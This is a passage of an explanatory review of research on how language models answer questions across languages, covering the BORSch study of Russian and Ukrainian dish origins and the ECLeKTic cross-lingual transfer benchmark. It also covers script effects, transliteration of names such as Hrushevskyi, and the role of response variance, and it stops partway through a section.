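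Most of the candidates were not food. In the first round, annotators reviewed about 6,400 candidates in Russian and kept 371, including some duplicates. A dish had to have several ingredients and a tie to a particular culture, so grilled chicken did not qualify. After three rounds, BORSch had 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian. WorldCuisines, an earlier collection based on Wikipedia, covers only 20.8% of the Russian and Ukrainian dishes in BORSch.

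One annotator fluent in Russian and another fluent in Ukrainian researched online where each dish came from. They listed more than one country for 20% of the dishes in Russian and 27% of those in Ukrainian. Chak-chak, a cake older than the Soviet Union, is listed under five countries: Russia (where it is Tatar and Bashkir), Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

Both lists also include many dishes from countries such as France and Italy. To compare the two languages, Lavrouk and colleagues kept only the post-Soviet dishes and translated or transliterated any missing names. This left 433 dishes with names in both languages, of which 174 had been on both lists, 126 only on the Russian one and 133 only on the Ukrainian one. A second annotator mostly agreed with the origins assigned to the dishes (Cohen's kappa 0.88). But the annotators relied on the same kind of web pages that models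 learn from, so a common mistake about a dish could appear in both the labels and the training text.

### Each language favours its own country

Lavrouk and colleagues tested two downloadable models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. They asked the models about each dish in five wordings, without answer options, and used a program to pick out the countries mentioned in each reply.

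A reply can be partly right, so they used the Jaccard score, which compares two sets:

J = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

Here P is the set of countries the model names and T is the set of true origins. The score is the number of countries in both sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a dish comes from Russia and Ukraine, but the model names only Russia. One country is in both sets and two are in at least one, so the score is 1/2. Naming Russia and Ukraine scores 1, adding Poland lowers that to 2/3, and naming only Poland scores 0. Chak-chak has five true origins, including Russia, so naming only Russia scores 1/5.

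Models named Russia too often when asked in Russian and Ukraine too often when asked in Ukrainian. The mix of dishes can't explain why the preferred country changes, because the same 433 dishes were used in both languages. It could explain a general preference for these two countries, since many of the dishes come from one or both of them.

The change is easiest to see in the dishes that belong to both countries, about 150 of the 433 (35%). For these dishes, the models named Russia more often than Ukraine when asked in Russian, and Ukraine more often when asked in Ukrainian. If a model names Russia in one language and Ukraine in the other for the same dish, it has learned both origins but gives only one in each language. The published totals don't show how often a model's answer changed this way for the same dish.

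The imbalance was larger in Russian than in Ukrainian, and larger when the model had the name of the dish than when it had only photographs. The name is a clue because a Ukrainian question contains the Ukrainian spelling, which may appear mostly on pages about Ukraine. However, the photograph questions went to different, image-capable versions of Llama and Qwen, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that the spelling matters.

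Some of the difference between the languages may come from how the questions are worded. Three of the five Russian questions ask where the dish originated, and the other two ask where people serve it or where it is popular. Only two of the Ukrainian questions ask about origin, while three ask where people cook the dish, eat it or consider it traditional. Those three can be answered with longer lists of countries, which would more often include both Russia and Ukraine. They also cause some true answers to be counted as errors, since people in Ukraine eat Georgian dishes too. The differences in wording don't explain why the Ukrainian answers favoured Ukraine.

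Lavrouk and colleagues report recall, the share of a country's dishes for which a model names that country, only in charts. They describe it as low for Russian and Ukrainian dishes, and say the models had trouble with dishes from the Caucasus (Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia) and Central Asia. A model can name Russia too often and still have low recall for Russia, if it names Russia for Georgian dishes and misses it for Russian ones. The charts may understate recall because they scale the answers for each country to add up to 100%, so a correct answer of "Russia and Ukraine" may count as only half right for each.

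### Russian names in Ukrainian text

Lavrouk and colleagues looked for the causes in mC4, starting with language mixing. *Surzhyk* is a general name for mixtures of Ukrainian and Russian. After Ukraine became independent in 1991, many Russian speakers there switched to Ukrainian but kept some Russian words, particularly nouns. Michele Berdy, in a 2008 comment on the blog Language Hat, described this kind of surzhyk as the speech of adults who were not used to speaking Ukrainian, especially in official settings.

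Dish names are useful for studying how Russian and Ukrainian mix in training text because a dish's names in the two languages often differ by only a few letters. "Pie" is «пиріг» in Ukrainian and «пирог» in Russian, and the average difference across 433 pairs of names is 2.3 letters. In the Ukrainian part of the mC4 training corpus, 41% of the mentions of dishes used the Russian name, while 17% of those in the Russian part used the Ukrainian name.

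A Russian name in Ukrainian text is not always surzhyk. The page may give the name in both languages, or the software that sorted pages by language may have mistaken a Russian page for a Ukrainian one. The Russian word «пирог» is also the stem of most forms of the Ukrainian word, such as «пирога» ("of a pie") and «пироги» ("pies"), so a search that matched parts of words would count correct Ukrainian as Russian. Lavrouk and colleagues don't explain how their search treated these endings, so the 41% could be too high.

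To test whether the mixing of Russian and Ukrainian names in Ukrainian text affects answers, the researchers took the dishes whose names differ between the languages, about 290 of the 433. For each dish, they subtracted the Russian name's count in Ukrainian mC4 from the Ukrainian name's count, then sorted the dishes into nine groups by the difference. When asked in Ukrainian about a dish's origin, Qwen did worst on dishes whose two names appeared about equally often. It did better when one name was much more common, even if that was the Russian name. Llama showed the same pattern more weakly.

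This fits the idea that a model learns less about a dish when the text divides its mentions between two names. But subtraction does not separate mixed names from rare dishes, as three invented dishes show:

| Dish | Mentions under Ukrainian name | Mentions under Russian name | Difference | Share under Russian name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 4,990 | +10 | 50% |
| B | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14% |
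| C | 9,000 | 1,000 | +8,000 | 10% |

Dishes A and B would be in the same group, although only A has heavily mixed names. A dish that is rare in the text always has a difference near zero, so the poor answers in the middle groups could be due to the dishes' rarity, whatever the language of the name.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two counts for models with public training text, such as Pythia 12B: how often a person or thing appears under any name, and how often it appears under the exact name in the question. Researchers could use both counts to compare dishes that are equally common overall but whose mentions are divided differently among their names.

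### Dishes beside the wrong country

If a Georgian dish often appears on pages that mention Russia, a model is more likely to answer "Russia" when asked where the dish comes from. Lavrouk and colleagues measured this with two figures for each dish in the full lists. The first is the number of documents that mention the dish together with its true country. The second is how often the true country is mentioned, as a share of all the times the dish appears with any country.

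Suppose one Georgian dish appears in 900 documents that mention Georgia and 2,100 that mention only other countries. Its count of correct mentions is 900 and its ratio is 30%. A second dish appears in 80 documents that mention Georgia and 20 that mention only other countries, so its count is 80 and its ratio is 80%.

Both models, in both languages, scored higher on dishes with more correct mentions, but the scores rose more steeply with the ratio. Lavrouk and colleagues conclude that it is critical that a dish not appear often with the wrong countries. By that reasoning, a model should do better on the dish with 80 correct mentions than on the one with 900.

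However, the slopes of the two lines are hard to compare because the counts have no upper limit and the ratio only runs from 0 to 1, so the slopes depend partly on how the charts are drawn. Predicting the score from the counts and the ratio together would show more clearly whether the ratio matters more.

The ratio also depends on how often people write about a country for any reason. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the published training text of the language model OLMo 2. A few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. Russian text presumably mentions Russia more than most other countries, so a Russian dish will have a high ratio in Russian text even if few pages discuss where the dish comes from, and a Kyrgyz dish will have a low one.

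A model that answered "Russia" to every question in Russian would therefore also score higher on dishes with a high ratio, without having learned anything about individual dishes. Comparing dishes from the same country would help rule this out. If Georgian dishes with a high ratio got better answers than Georgian dishes with a low ratio, the general frequency of the word "Georgia" could not explain the difference.

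### Poor web scraping

To find out why dishes appear with the wrong countries, Lavrouk and colleagues examined 400 sentences containing such mismatches in each of Russian, Ukrainian and English. No dish could appear more than three times in a sample. Web scraping errors caused many of the Russian and Ukrainian cases but few of the English ones. When a scraper fails to separate the main text of a page from its menus, links and advertisements, a recipe can end up in the same "sentence" as a list of countries from elsewhere on the page.

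Other cases had more ordinary causes. Some pages gave the wrong origin for a dish, and others mentioned a place that had nothing to do with the food. Some names have several meanings, so an image search for "fennek", a Maltese dish, also returned pictures of a fox and a machine.

If scraping errors are a main source of wrong pairings, part of the problem is how developers process Russian and Ukrainian pages rather than what people write on them. The comparison with English is not exact, though, because the English dishes all came from Wikidata, while the Russian and Ukrainian lists also included dishes found in mC4, and those dishes may appear more often on badly formatted recipe sites.

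The samples also contain only wrong pairings, so they can show what causes most of the errors in each language, but not what share of all food text has scraping errors. The ratios came from whole documents, where a dish and a country can be many paragraphs apart, so scraping errors may explain less of the ratios than of the sampled sentences.

### Recognising and describing a dish

A model may recognize a dish without being able to identify where it comes from. Lavrouk and colleagues gave the models that accept images up to ten photographs of each dish and asked for its name. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected name, with at most one letter different. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six countries.

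| Dishes from | Llama 3.2, Russian | Llama 3.2, Ukrainian | Qwen2, Russian | Qwen2, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Ukraine | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Belarus | 6 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Moldova | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Georgia | 17 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| Kazakhstan | 15 | 14 | 10 | 16 |

Asking in Ukrainian did not help either model name Ukrainian dishes. Both models named a larger share of Russian dishes when asked in Russian, but the differences are only two and four points. The scores for some countries are based on few dishes. For instance, the Russian list has 12 dishes from Moldova and the Ukrainian list has 10, and some may be on both.

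Georgian dishes were mostly easier for the models to name than Ukrainian ones, even though the models had trouble identifying the origins of dishes from the Caucasus. The two tasks differ because a model can get an origin right by guessing a likely country, but it can't guess a dish's name so easily.

Models were best at naming dishes that Ukrainian text usually calls by one name, especially if that name is Ukrainian. Rare dishes complicate this result in the same way as the result on origins. The marking is also a problem, because the Russian «пирог» is only one letter away from the Ukrainian «пиріг» and would count as a correct Ukrainian answer. The test therefore doesn't always show whether a model replied with the Russian name.

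In the last test, text-only models had to describe each dish's appearance without naming it. Lavrouk and colleagues translated the descriptions into English and had an image generator draw them. Another program measured how closely each drawing resembled real photographs of the dish. A Russian description of bliny as stacked, thin, golden discs scored 0.93 out of 1. A Ukrainian description of a salad called «Лисичка» ("little fox") scored only 0.24. The model had evidently based its description on the name, because it described a fox made of food, with olives for eyes.

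This indirect method measured description fairly well. An annotator rated 100 descriptions per model in each language against the photographs, and the ratings correlated with the automatic scores at about 0.8.

The models described dishes better in Russian than in Ukrainian, including dishes from Ukraine. So the local language isn't automatically better for local subjects, at least when a closely related language has far more text, some of it about the same country. But describing a dish requires more fluent writing than naming a country. The models may know what a dish looks like equally well in both languages but write worse in Ukrainian, or the translation into English may have lost more from the Ukrainian descriptions.

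The French and Italian dishes in BORSch could serve as a control. If Russian's lead over Ukrainian were smaller on Ukrainian dishes than on French and Italian ones, asking in Ukrainian would seem to give models some extra access to facts about Ukrainian food.

Models' scores for describing a dish and for identifying its origin were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.12 to 0.19 for the text questions, depending on the model and language. A model's origin score is therefore weak evidence of what else it knows about a dish.

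### What counts from one corpus can prove

Lavrouk and colleagues did not have the text that Llama and Qwen were trained on, so they used mC4 as a stand-in. This is reasonable for a rough estimate, because large training collections draw on much of the same public web, and a dish that is common in one is probably common in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) goes further and uses general word frequency, from a mixture of web pages, news and Wikipedia, to estimate how often each country appears in models' training data, partly because the same estimate then works for models whose training data is private.

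mC4 is a less reliable stand-in for a model's training text when it comes to scraping errors and mixed names. Developers use their own software to extract text, remove duplicates and sort pages by language, and different software makes different mistakes. A list of countries scraped along with a recipe in mC4 may be absent from Llama's version of the same page. The correlation between mC4 and the models' answers can help predict which dishes they will get wrong, but it can't show that the text in mC4 caused the mistakes.

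Famous dishes also appear often in every collection, and a model may have learned about them from another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested for this kind of transfer by removing every mention of certain subjects from a Persian collection, training a model further on what was left, and asking it about those subjects in Persian. The model was more likely to answer correctly when the subject was common in its English training text.

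The model also did better on subjects that had appeared more often in the Persian text before the removal. It never saw those mentions, so the likely explanation is that subjects well known in Persian tend to be well known in English too. The correlation between Ukrainian mC4 and answers in Ukrainian could arise in the same way, if the models learned about popular dishes from Russian or English pages.

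The Persian experiment is stronger evidence than BORSch because the researchers changed the training text. But they removed Persian mentions without varying the English ones, so the link with English frequency is still a correlation. To test the explanations for BORSch directly, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on Ukrainian text with its mixed names and one on the same text with the Russian names replaced. They could run a similar test by correcting wrong countries in the text.

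An easier improvement would be to count the dishes in an open model's actual training text, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* does for countries, if that text includes enough Russian and Ukrainian. Lavrouk and colleagues say they chose mC4 because newer collections lack multilingual text, but the HPLT collection has billions of words in both languages. Repeating the counts on HPLT would at least show whether the 41% and the scraping errors are peculiar to mC4.

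The date of the text also matters. Lavrouk and colleagues searched pages from 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion, and note that attitudes to the two languages in Ukraine have changed rapidly since. Newer Ukrainian pages may contain fewer Russian names. The models studied are from 2024, and the strongest current ones do much better on other cultural questions in Russian, but we can't infer from this whether they still favour Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

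## Why facts fail to carry across languages and alphabets

Counting dishes in web pages gives a rough idea of what a model could have learned in each language. It can't show whether the model can use a fact learned in one language when answering in another, because the same dish may appear in both Russian and Ukrainian text. Testing this transfer requires facts recorded mainly in one language.

For their test *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia in 12 languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, they took 100 articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. One is about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

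Google's model Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added details that a foreign reader would need, such as specifying the Israeli version of "Survivor". Software then translated the questions into the other 11 languages, and people corrected the translations. The final set has 384 questions, or 4,608 counting every language version.

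The scores may overstate transfer, because a model's training data can include a fact in a given language even when that language's Wikipedia has no article on the subject. For example, an English film site may mention Meister, and a model that learned his name there would seem to have transferred it from German.

### Two scores

ECLeKTic has two scores:

- Overall = questions right in both the source and the target language / all questions
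- Transfer = questions right in both the source and the target language / questions right in the source language

Suppose a model is asked 100 German questions in both German and Japanese. It gets 60 right in German, 39 of those right in Japanese too, and another 5 right only in Japanese. Its overall score is 39% (39/100) and its transfer score is 65% (39/60). The 5 extra answers count towards neither score, so ECLeKTic measures how often a model loses a correct answer when the question is translated, but not how often it gains one.

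The last column below shows the share of questions the model got right in the source language, calculated by dividing the overall score by the transfer score.

| Model | Overall (%) | Transfer (%) | Right in the source language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 |

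These results are from early 2025. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score because it knew more of the facts in their source languages, not because it transferred them better than GPT-4o.

### Newer and larger models

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran 20 model versions on ECLeKTic. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest transfer score, 78.0%. Bajpai's team asked each question ten times and had three models vote on each answer, while Goldman and colleagues used a single judge that could see the source passage. The two sets of scores are therefore only roughly comparable.

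Bajpai and colleagues also argue that the transfer score can rise even when transfer doesn't improve. For example, a model with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly in any language would lose no accuracy when the language changed. But it would correctly answer in Japanese only half of the questions it got right in German, so its transfer score would be 50%. A model that is more confident in the correct answers would score higher, even if changing the language affected both models equally.

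To correct for this, they compare how often a model answers each question correctly in the source language (*s*) and in the other languages (*t*), and fit the line *t* = *ms*. They call the slope *m* the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. It would be 100% if changing the language made no difference.

| Model | Transfer score (%) | HAT score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 44.9 | 60.4 |
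| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

The transfer score rose by 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but the HAT score rose by only 3. Most of the apparent progress came from better recall in the source language. Reasoning before answering helped much more, raising the HAT score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 21 points. The Gemini models reasoned almost entirely in English, but Bajpai and colleagues did not see them translate whole questions first.

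Making a model larger helps transfer only up to a point. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters. A further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points to transfer, while the overall score kept improving. Gemma 3's HAT scores also leveled off, at 48%, 56%, 64% and 64% for the models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger models learned more facts in each source language without getting much better at using them in other languages.

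The amount of text in the target language seems to matter less than one might expect. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, which attributes many of these failures to unstable answers, reports that GPT-5 scored 45.3 for transfer into languages with less text and 45.8 for languages with more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.7 and 46.8.

### What hints recover

If a model fails to answer a question in Japanese because it can't retrieve a fact it learned in German, a hint about where to look should help. Goldman and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

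| Added to the question | Overall (%) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| The title of the source article | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| The source passage itself | 94.3 | 96.0 |

When given the passage, the model answered nearly every question, so it could understand the questions and write the answers in all 12 languages. Its main difficulty was recalling the facts.

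Including the article's title removed about a third of the transfer failures, but not only by connecting the two languages. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score again shows that accuracy in the source language rose from about 55% to 63%. A title in the original language evidently helps the model recall a fact even when the question is already in that language.

Models can also supply part of this hint themselves. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to consider where a fact comes from and then choose a language to reason in. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic's translated questions by 15 points, compared with 9 for reasoning in English and 6 for reasoning in the question's language. The models did slightly better when they chose the language (53.1%) than when the researchers told them which one to use (51.0%).

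### Alphabet or language

Transfer varied widely between pairs of languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese into Japanese) to 100% (German into Indonesian). These extremes come from very few questions. Only 28 were in Portuguese, so 23.5% must mean 4 right out of 17. But Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages and shares their Latin alphabet, did about as well with them as they did with one another.

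To separate the effect of the alphabet from other causes, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The study, from Google Research, covers five downloadable reasoning models on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. The regression predicts whether an answer is right from these factors:

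- which model answered
- the source language, since some languages' questions are harder
- the model's reading comprehension in the language of the question
- whether that language and the source language share a script, belong to the same family, or are the same language

The reading scores serve as a measure of proficiency. They come from Belebele, a test that supplies a passage with each question, so answering requires no outside knowledge.

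A shared script raised the chance of a right answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Suppose someone translates Portuguese questions into Spanish and Hindi, and the model reads both languages equally well. The regression predicts about 12 more right answers per hundred in Spanish than in Hindi. If the model's reading score were also 10 points lower in Hindi, the predicted difference would grow to about 22.

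Sharing a language family had no significant effect, and neither did sharing the language itself. The second result is surprising because it suggests that asking in Portuguese has no clear advantage over asking in Spanish once reading skill is accounted for. However, a question in its source language always shares the script and family too, so the regression can't easily separate these effects. Either effect may also be real but too small to detect.

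The evidence on shared scripts comes mostly from languages that use the Latin alphabet. Seven of ECLeKTic's 12 languages use it, and few pairs among the other five share a script. The translated questions in MultiLoKo are all translated from or into English. People in countries that use the Latin alphabet may also write more about each other's countries, which would make transfer between their languages look easier.

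Bajpai and colleagues found that the average HAT score on ECLeKTic was 79.1% between languages with the same script and 61.7% between languages with different ones. On school mathematics the difference was only half a point, and on general academic questions models did slightly better across scripts. A different alphabet therefore seems to interfere with recalling local facts more than with reasoning.

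*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* also found that very little English knowledge about the removed subjects carried over into Persian when the wrong answers were hard to rule out by association. Persian and English share no letters and almost no vocabulary, and the experiment didn't include a second language in the Latin alphabet, so it can't show which of these differences matters.

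### Giving the model the original name

A fact may fail to carry across alphabets because the model doesn't connect a translated name with the original. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this on ECLeKTic by supplying the first sentence of a model's reasoning, which gave the key name from the question in its original language and script. The control used the same opening without the name.

| Model | Different script, without → with name (%) | Same script, without → with name (%) |
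|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 → 20.7 | 24.8 → 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 → 28.6 | 32.7 → 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 → 24.7 | 30.1 → 31.2 |

In the study, including the original name raised scores by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. Based on its table, the average gap between the two kinds of question shrank from about 6.5 points to 5, so names account for perhaps a quarter of the gap, at least in these models.

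The gain is much smaller than the 13 points that article titles added to Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall score. An article's title may identify the subject more precisely than a name taken from the question. Gemini also got over half of the facts right in their source languages, so there was probably more knowledge to recover.

Bandarkar and colleagues then trained two models to think about spelling before answering. Gemini wrote the training examples, in which a reasoner works out which original name a strange spelling might stand for. In one, the reasoner gets a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out and guesses that the name means the video game *Zelda*. The researchers quickly checked some of the answers and found them valid, but correctness mattered little to them because they wanted to teach a habit rather than facts.

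GPT-OSS-120B improved modestly after training on 599 examples, as did Qwen3-30B after training on 387, mainly on questions that crossed scripts and in languages with less text. This suggests that the models already held some of the facts that had seemed to be missing. A stronger test would also train a model on the same number of ordinary reasoning examples, since any extra training might help a little.

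A more basic problem is that translated questions may be more ambiguous when the script changes, because an obscure name may have no agreed spelling in another alphabet. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that this could affect the regression, but consider the two experiments separate from it because these measure improvement on the same questions. However, supplying the original name also fixes an ambiguous translation. If a person from the source country couldn't recognise the translated name either, the fault would be in the question, not the model.

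### One Ukrainian name in several spellings

The English spelling of a name can depend on which language the writer transliterates it from. The surname of Mykhailo Hrushevskyi, who led the Ukrainian People's Republic until April 1918, begins with «г», which stands for a sound like "h" in Ukrainian but usually "g" in Russian. His surname can therefore begin with either H or G in English.

| Language of the text | Common spellings |
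|---|---|
| Ukrainian | Михайло Грушевський |
| Russian | Михаил Грушевский |
| English, from Ukrainian | Mykhailo Hrushevskyi, Hrushevsky or Hrushevs'kyi |
| English, from Russian | Mikhail Grushevsky or Grushevskii |
| German | Mychajlo Hruschewskyj |
| Polish | Mychajło Hruszewski |

The Ukrainian and Russian surnames have the same first seven letters and differ only by the soft sign «ь», so a model may split them into some of the same tokens. Computers store Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters, so the Latin spellings share no letters with the Cyrillic ones. The model has to learn that they refer to the same man from text that uses both alphabets or describes him in similar ways.

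A name's spelling can cause trouble in both the question and the answer. If an English question asks what "Grushevsky" wrote, the model has to connect that spelling with what it learned about «Грушевський». If his name is the answer, the model may recall him correctly but write "Hrushevsky", which exact matching will reject if the answer key has "Hrushevskyi". Including the original name in the question helps with the first problem, but fixing the second requires better marking.

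Some names are hard to match even when two languages share an alphabet. The southern Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv is «Миколаїв» in Ukrainian but «Николаев» in Russian, so even the first letters differ.

### Whether Ukrainian facts carry better into Russian

If the effect of a shared script extends to Cyrillic, facts learned in Ukrainian should carry over more easily into Russian than into English. ECLeKTic can't test this because it includes neither language. In CUS-QA, Llama 3.3 did about as well on the Ukrainian questions when they were asked in English as when they were asked in Ukrainian, so a change of alphabet doesn't always lower the score.

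The most direct evidence that models share facts across languages comes from editing them. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) altered a model's parameters so that it gave a chosen wrong answer to a question in one language, then asked the same question in others. If changing Alan Turing's birthplace in Russian also changes it in Ukrainian, the model probably stores the fact in a form that both languages use. They tested models of about seven billion parameters on general facts in 13 languages.

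As predicted, edits spread more among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian than between them and languages written in the Latin alphabet. But many names are spelled almost the same in Russian and Ukrainian, so an edit that makes the model more likely to write a certain Cyrillic word could affect both languages without changing a shared fact.

Right answers followed the opposite pattern. A model that answered a question correctly in one Cyrillic language was more likely to answer it correctly in a Latin-script language (about 40 to 60%) than in another Cyrillic one. The models answered far more questions correctly in English and similar languages, so they would often have learned the same fact there separately. That explanation works for Turing's birthplace but less well for a fact that rarely appears in English, such as the colours of a Ukrainian football club. Shared storage with Russian could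 matter more for such local facts.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 general facts through the training of OLMo-7B, a mainly English model whose training text is public. After they removed facts written identically in any two of the languages studied, the model got 241 right in Ukrainian, and 238 of those appeared in Ukrainian spelling in fewer than 219 documents. The model could have learned facts this rare in Ukrainian from another language, although a hundred documents may be enough to learn a fact directly from Ukrainian text.

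Liu and colleagues suspect that the rare facts the model knew in Ukrainian came mainly from Russian. In most languages, the internal representation of a question about a rare fact was closer to that of the English version when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. In Ukrainian, this difference was small. During training, the model's accuracy on these facts rose along a similar path in Ukrainian and Russian, and consistency between the two languages was higher than between most pairs with different alphabets.

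Part of that consistency simply reflects how accurate the model is in each language. It got about 22% of the facts right in Ukrainian, 31% in Russian and 82% in English. Even if every fact it got right in Ukrainian was also right in English, consistency between the two could be no higher than 22/82, or about 27%. The limit for Ukrainian and Russian is 22/31, or about 71%. Two languages in which a model is similarly weak can therefore look more closely connected than two in which its accuracy is very different.

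### The closest test with all three languages

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked 14 downloadable models which country a city, artist, politician or landmark belongs to. Their test has about 800 such questions on 13 countries, including Ukraine and Russia, each in 13 languages, including Ukrainian, Russian and English.

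They compare a model's error rate on questions about a country in its own language (*a*) with its error rate when the language and country don't match (*n*). From these, they calculate three scores:

- Factual recall = 3/2 × (1 / (*a* + *n* + 1) − 1/3)
- Knowledge transferability = 2 × (1 / (|*a* − *n*| + 1) − 1/2)
- X-FaKT = the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either score is low

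Llama 3 70B did best, with error rates of 2.4% and 9.9%. These give scores of about 0.84 for recall, 0.86 for transferability and 0.85 for X-FaKT. The transferability score can mislead on its own, because a model with two equal error rates gets a perfect 1 even if both are high.

All 14 models made fewer mistakes when the question's language matched the artist's country. But the right answer to every question in Ukrainian about a Ukrainian artist is "Ukraine", so a model that tends to name the language's own country, as GPT-3.5 does in Persian, would produce the same result. That tendency would also cause errors when someone asks in Russian about a Ukrainian artist, even if the model recognizes the name equally well in both languages.

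Aggarwal and colleagues found similar error patterns in Russian and Ukrainian, which they attribute to the shared script. Turkish and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet, did better than their small share of training text would suggest. The error rates for Ukrainian facts in Russian and in English appear only in charts for individual models, so there is no exact figure for comparing the two languages.

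Serbian could help separate the effect of the alphabet from that of the language, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses software to convert Serbian sentences from one alphabet to the other, which changes the letters but not the words or grammar. Researchers could do the same with questions about Serbian history. If a model answered them correctly in Cyrillic but not in Latin letters, neither translation nor an unfamiliar language could explain the failure.

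## Missing knowledge versus unstable answers

A language model's output is partly random, so asking the same question twice in the same language can produce different answers. Most comparisons so far nonetheless treat a fact as lost when a model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another. A wrong answer in Russian may mean that the model can't retrieve the fact when asked in Russian, or that it is less likely to give the right answer in Russian but would do so on another try.

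Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that the second explanation covers most cases. (The transfer scores given earlier for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 come from another version of this Google DeepMind paper, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*.)

### Biased and unbiased errors

For example, Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, has a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gives its founding year as 1992 when asked in Hindi, but is often wrong when asked in Hebrew.

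When the researchers collected a hundred answers, those in other languages were scattered around 1992. If the model hadn't recognised the name in Hebrew, it would have had to guess, and its answers could have been centuries off. Piratla and colleagues call an error *biased* if the model's most likely answer changes with the language, and *unbiased* if that answer stays the same but the model gives it less often.

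But an average near 1992 doesn't prove that 1992 is the most likely answer. The answers 1984, 1986, 1998 and 2000 average 1992, and all four are wrong. With the usual amount of randomness, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. With the randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues regard 1986 as a side effect of that setting. This is possible, because picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always lead to the most likely answer, but the averages alone don't show whether that happened here.

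### Why voting fixes only one kind of error

Suppose a question has three possible answers. In the source language, the model gives the right one with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. Piratla and colleagues represent lower confidence in the target language by shrinking the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If *p* is the probability of an answer in the source language, its probability in the target language is

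*q* = *p*^γ / (sum of *p*^γ over all the answers),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Halving the logits means γ = ½, so we take the square root of each probability and rescale. The square roots are 0.894, 0.316 and 0.316, which add up to 1.527. Dividing by this sum gives about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21.

The right answer is still the most likely one, but a single try produces it 59% of the time, compared with 80% in the source language. One answer from each language would match only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.59 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.21). Even two answers in the source language would match 66% of the time.

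Suppose we ask the question ten times in each language and keep the most common answer, breaking ties at random. The second row below shows a biased error, where one wrong answer has the 0.59 in the target language.

| Favourite answer in the two languages | Single answers match | Most common of ten match |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 51% | 87% |
| Different | 24% | 7% |

With 30 tries, the first row would reach about 99%. Voting therefore closes the gap if the errors are unbiased, but if the errors are biased, it makes the answers in the two languages differ more consistently.

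Voting can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong in both languages. An unbiased error can also be almost as bad as missing knowledge. With γ = 0.1, the probabilities in the example become 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, so a user who asks once gets little more than a guess, and a reliable vote would take hundreds of tries.

### Ten answers per question

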